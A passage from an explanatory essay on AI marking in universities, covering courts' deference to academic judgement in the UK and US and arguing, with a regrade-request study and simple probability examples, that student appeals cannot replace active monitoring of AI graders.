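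Hurried human marking raises a similar problem. Wonkhe's *Academic judgement now that's magic* describes complaints from academics whose workload models allowed 15 minutes to read, grade and give feedback on a 2,000-word essay. The article imagines a judge telling a university that it must take more care if it wants to rely on academic judgement. A university that defends its AI marking by pointing to how quickly its staff mark could therefore invite scrutiny of both.

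The OIA has had little chance to settle the question. According to its *Casework note*, it has received few complaints about AI, almost all of them from students accused of misconduct.

### Deference in American courts

American courts also defer to academic decisions, but under case law rather than a statute like the 2004 Act. In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a public university didn't need to hold a formal hearing before dismissing a medical student for academic reasons. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), it upheld the dismissal of a student who had failed an important medical exam.

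The *Ewing* judgment allows courts to override an academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted norms that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". A student could therefore argue, along similar lines to Dickinson, that an instructor who clicked "Confirm" without reading the work exercised no professional judgement.

The argument would be hard to win over a single essay, because both cases were about dismissal from a public university, which is far more serious. American students also have no national equivalent of the OIA. For most of them, the university's own procedure is the only realistic way to contest a mark, so a right to human review like Utah's is especially valuable.

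### Why appeals cannot replace monitoring

Even a good appeals procedure normally starts only when a student asks, and some students are more willing to ask than others. Li and Zafar (2023), in *Ask and You Shall Receive?*, used administrative data from a large public university and found that male students were 18.6% more likely than female students to receive favourable grade changes from instructors. The difference is relative, so if instructors raised 100 of every 10,000 women's grades, they would raise about 119 of every 10,000 men's.

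Surveys of students and instructors showed that regrade requests were common. Men and women differed more in how often they asked than in whether they ever asked. In an experiment with real incentives, men were willing to pay more for the chance to request a regrade. Differences in beliefs and personality explained almost a third of this gap.

The study was not about AI grading, and men's higher rate of successful grade changes doesn't show whether their original grades were more often wrong. But it suggests that appeals could make an AI grader's errors unfair to one group, even if they were neutral at first. If the grader gave men and women equally harsh marks, and men contested them more often, appeals would leave more of the errors against women uncorrected.

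Appeals can also miss a fault completely. Suppose an AI grader wrongly takes six marks off five students, each of whom has a 10% chance of contesting the result. The chance that nobody does so is:

0.9^5 = 59%

If the same fault affects 40 students, at least one will almost certainly complain, but on average only four will. The other 36 will each lose six marks unless the department looks for them.

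Students have even less reason to report marks that are too generous. If an AI grader pulls marks toward the middle, appeals may restore some of what strong students lost, but students who wrote weak essays will keep their extra marks. The average mark will then rise, even if it was right before the appeals.

A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that an AI grader is accurate. Only two students on the New York University course asked for a re-mark, but the others may have been satisfied, unsure of their chances or pleased with a mark that was too high. Appeals are still worth recording by question and by student group, because several complaints about the same question may reveal a fault that routine samples missed.
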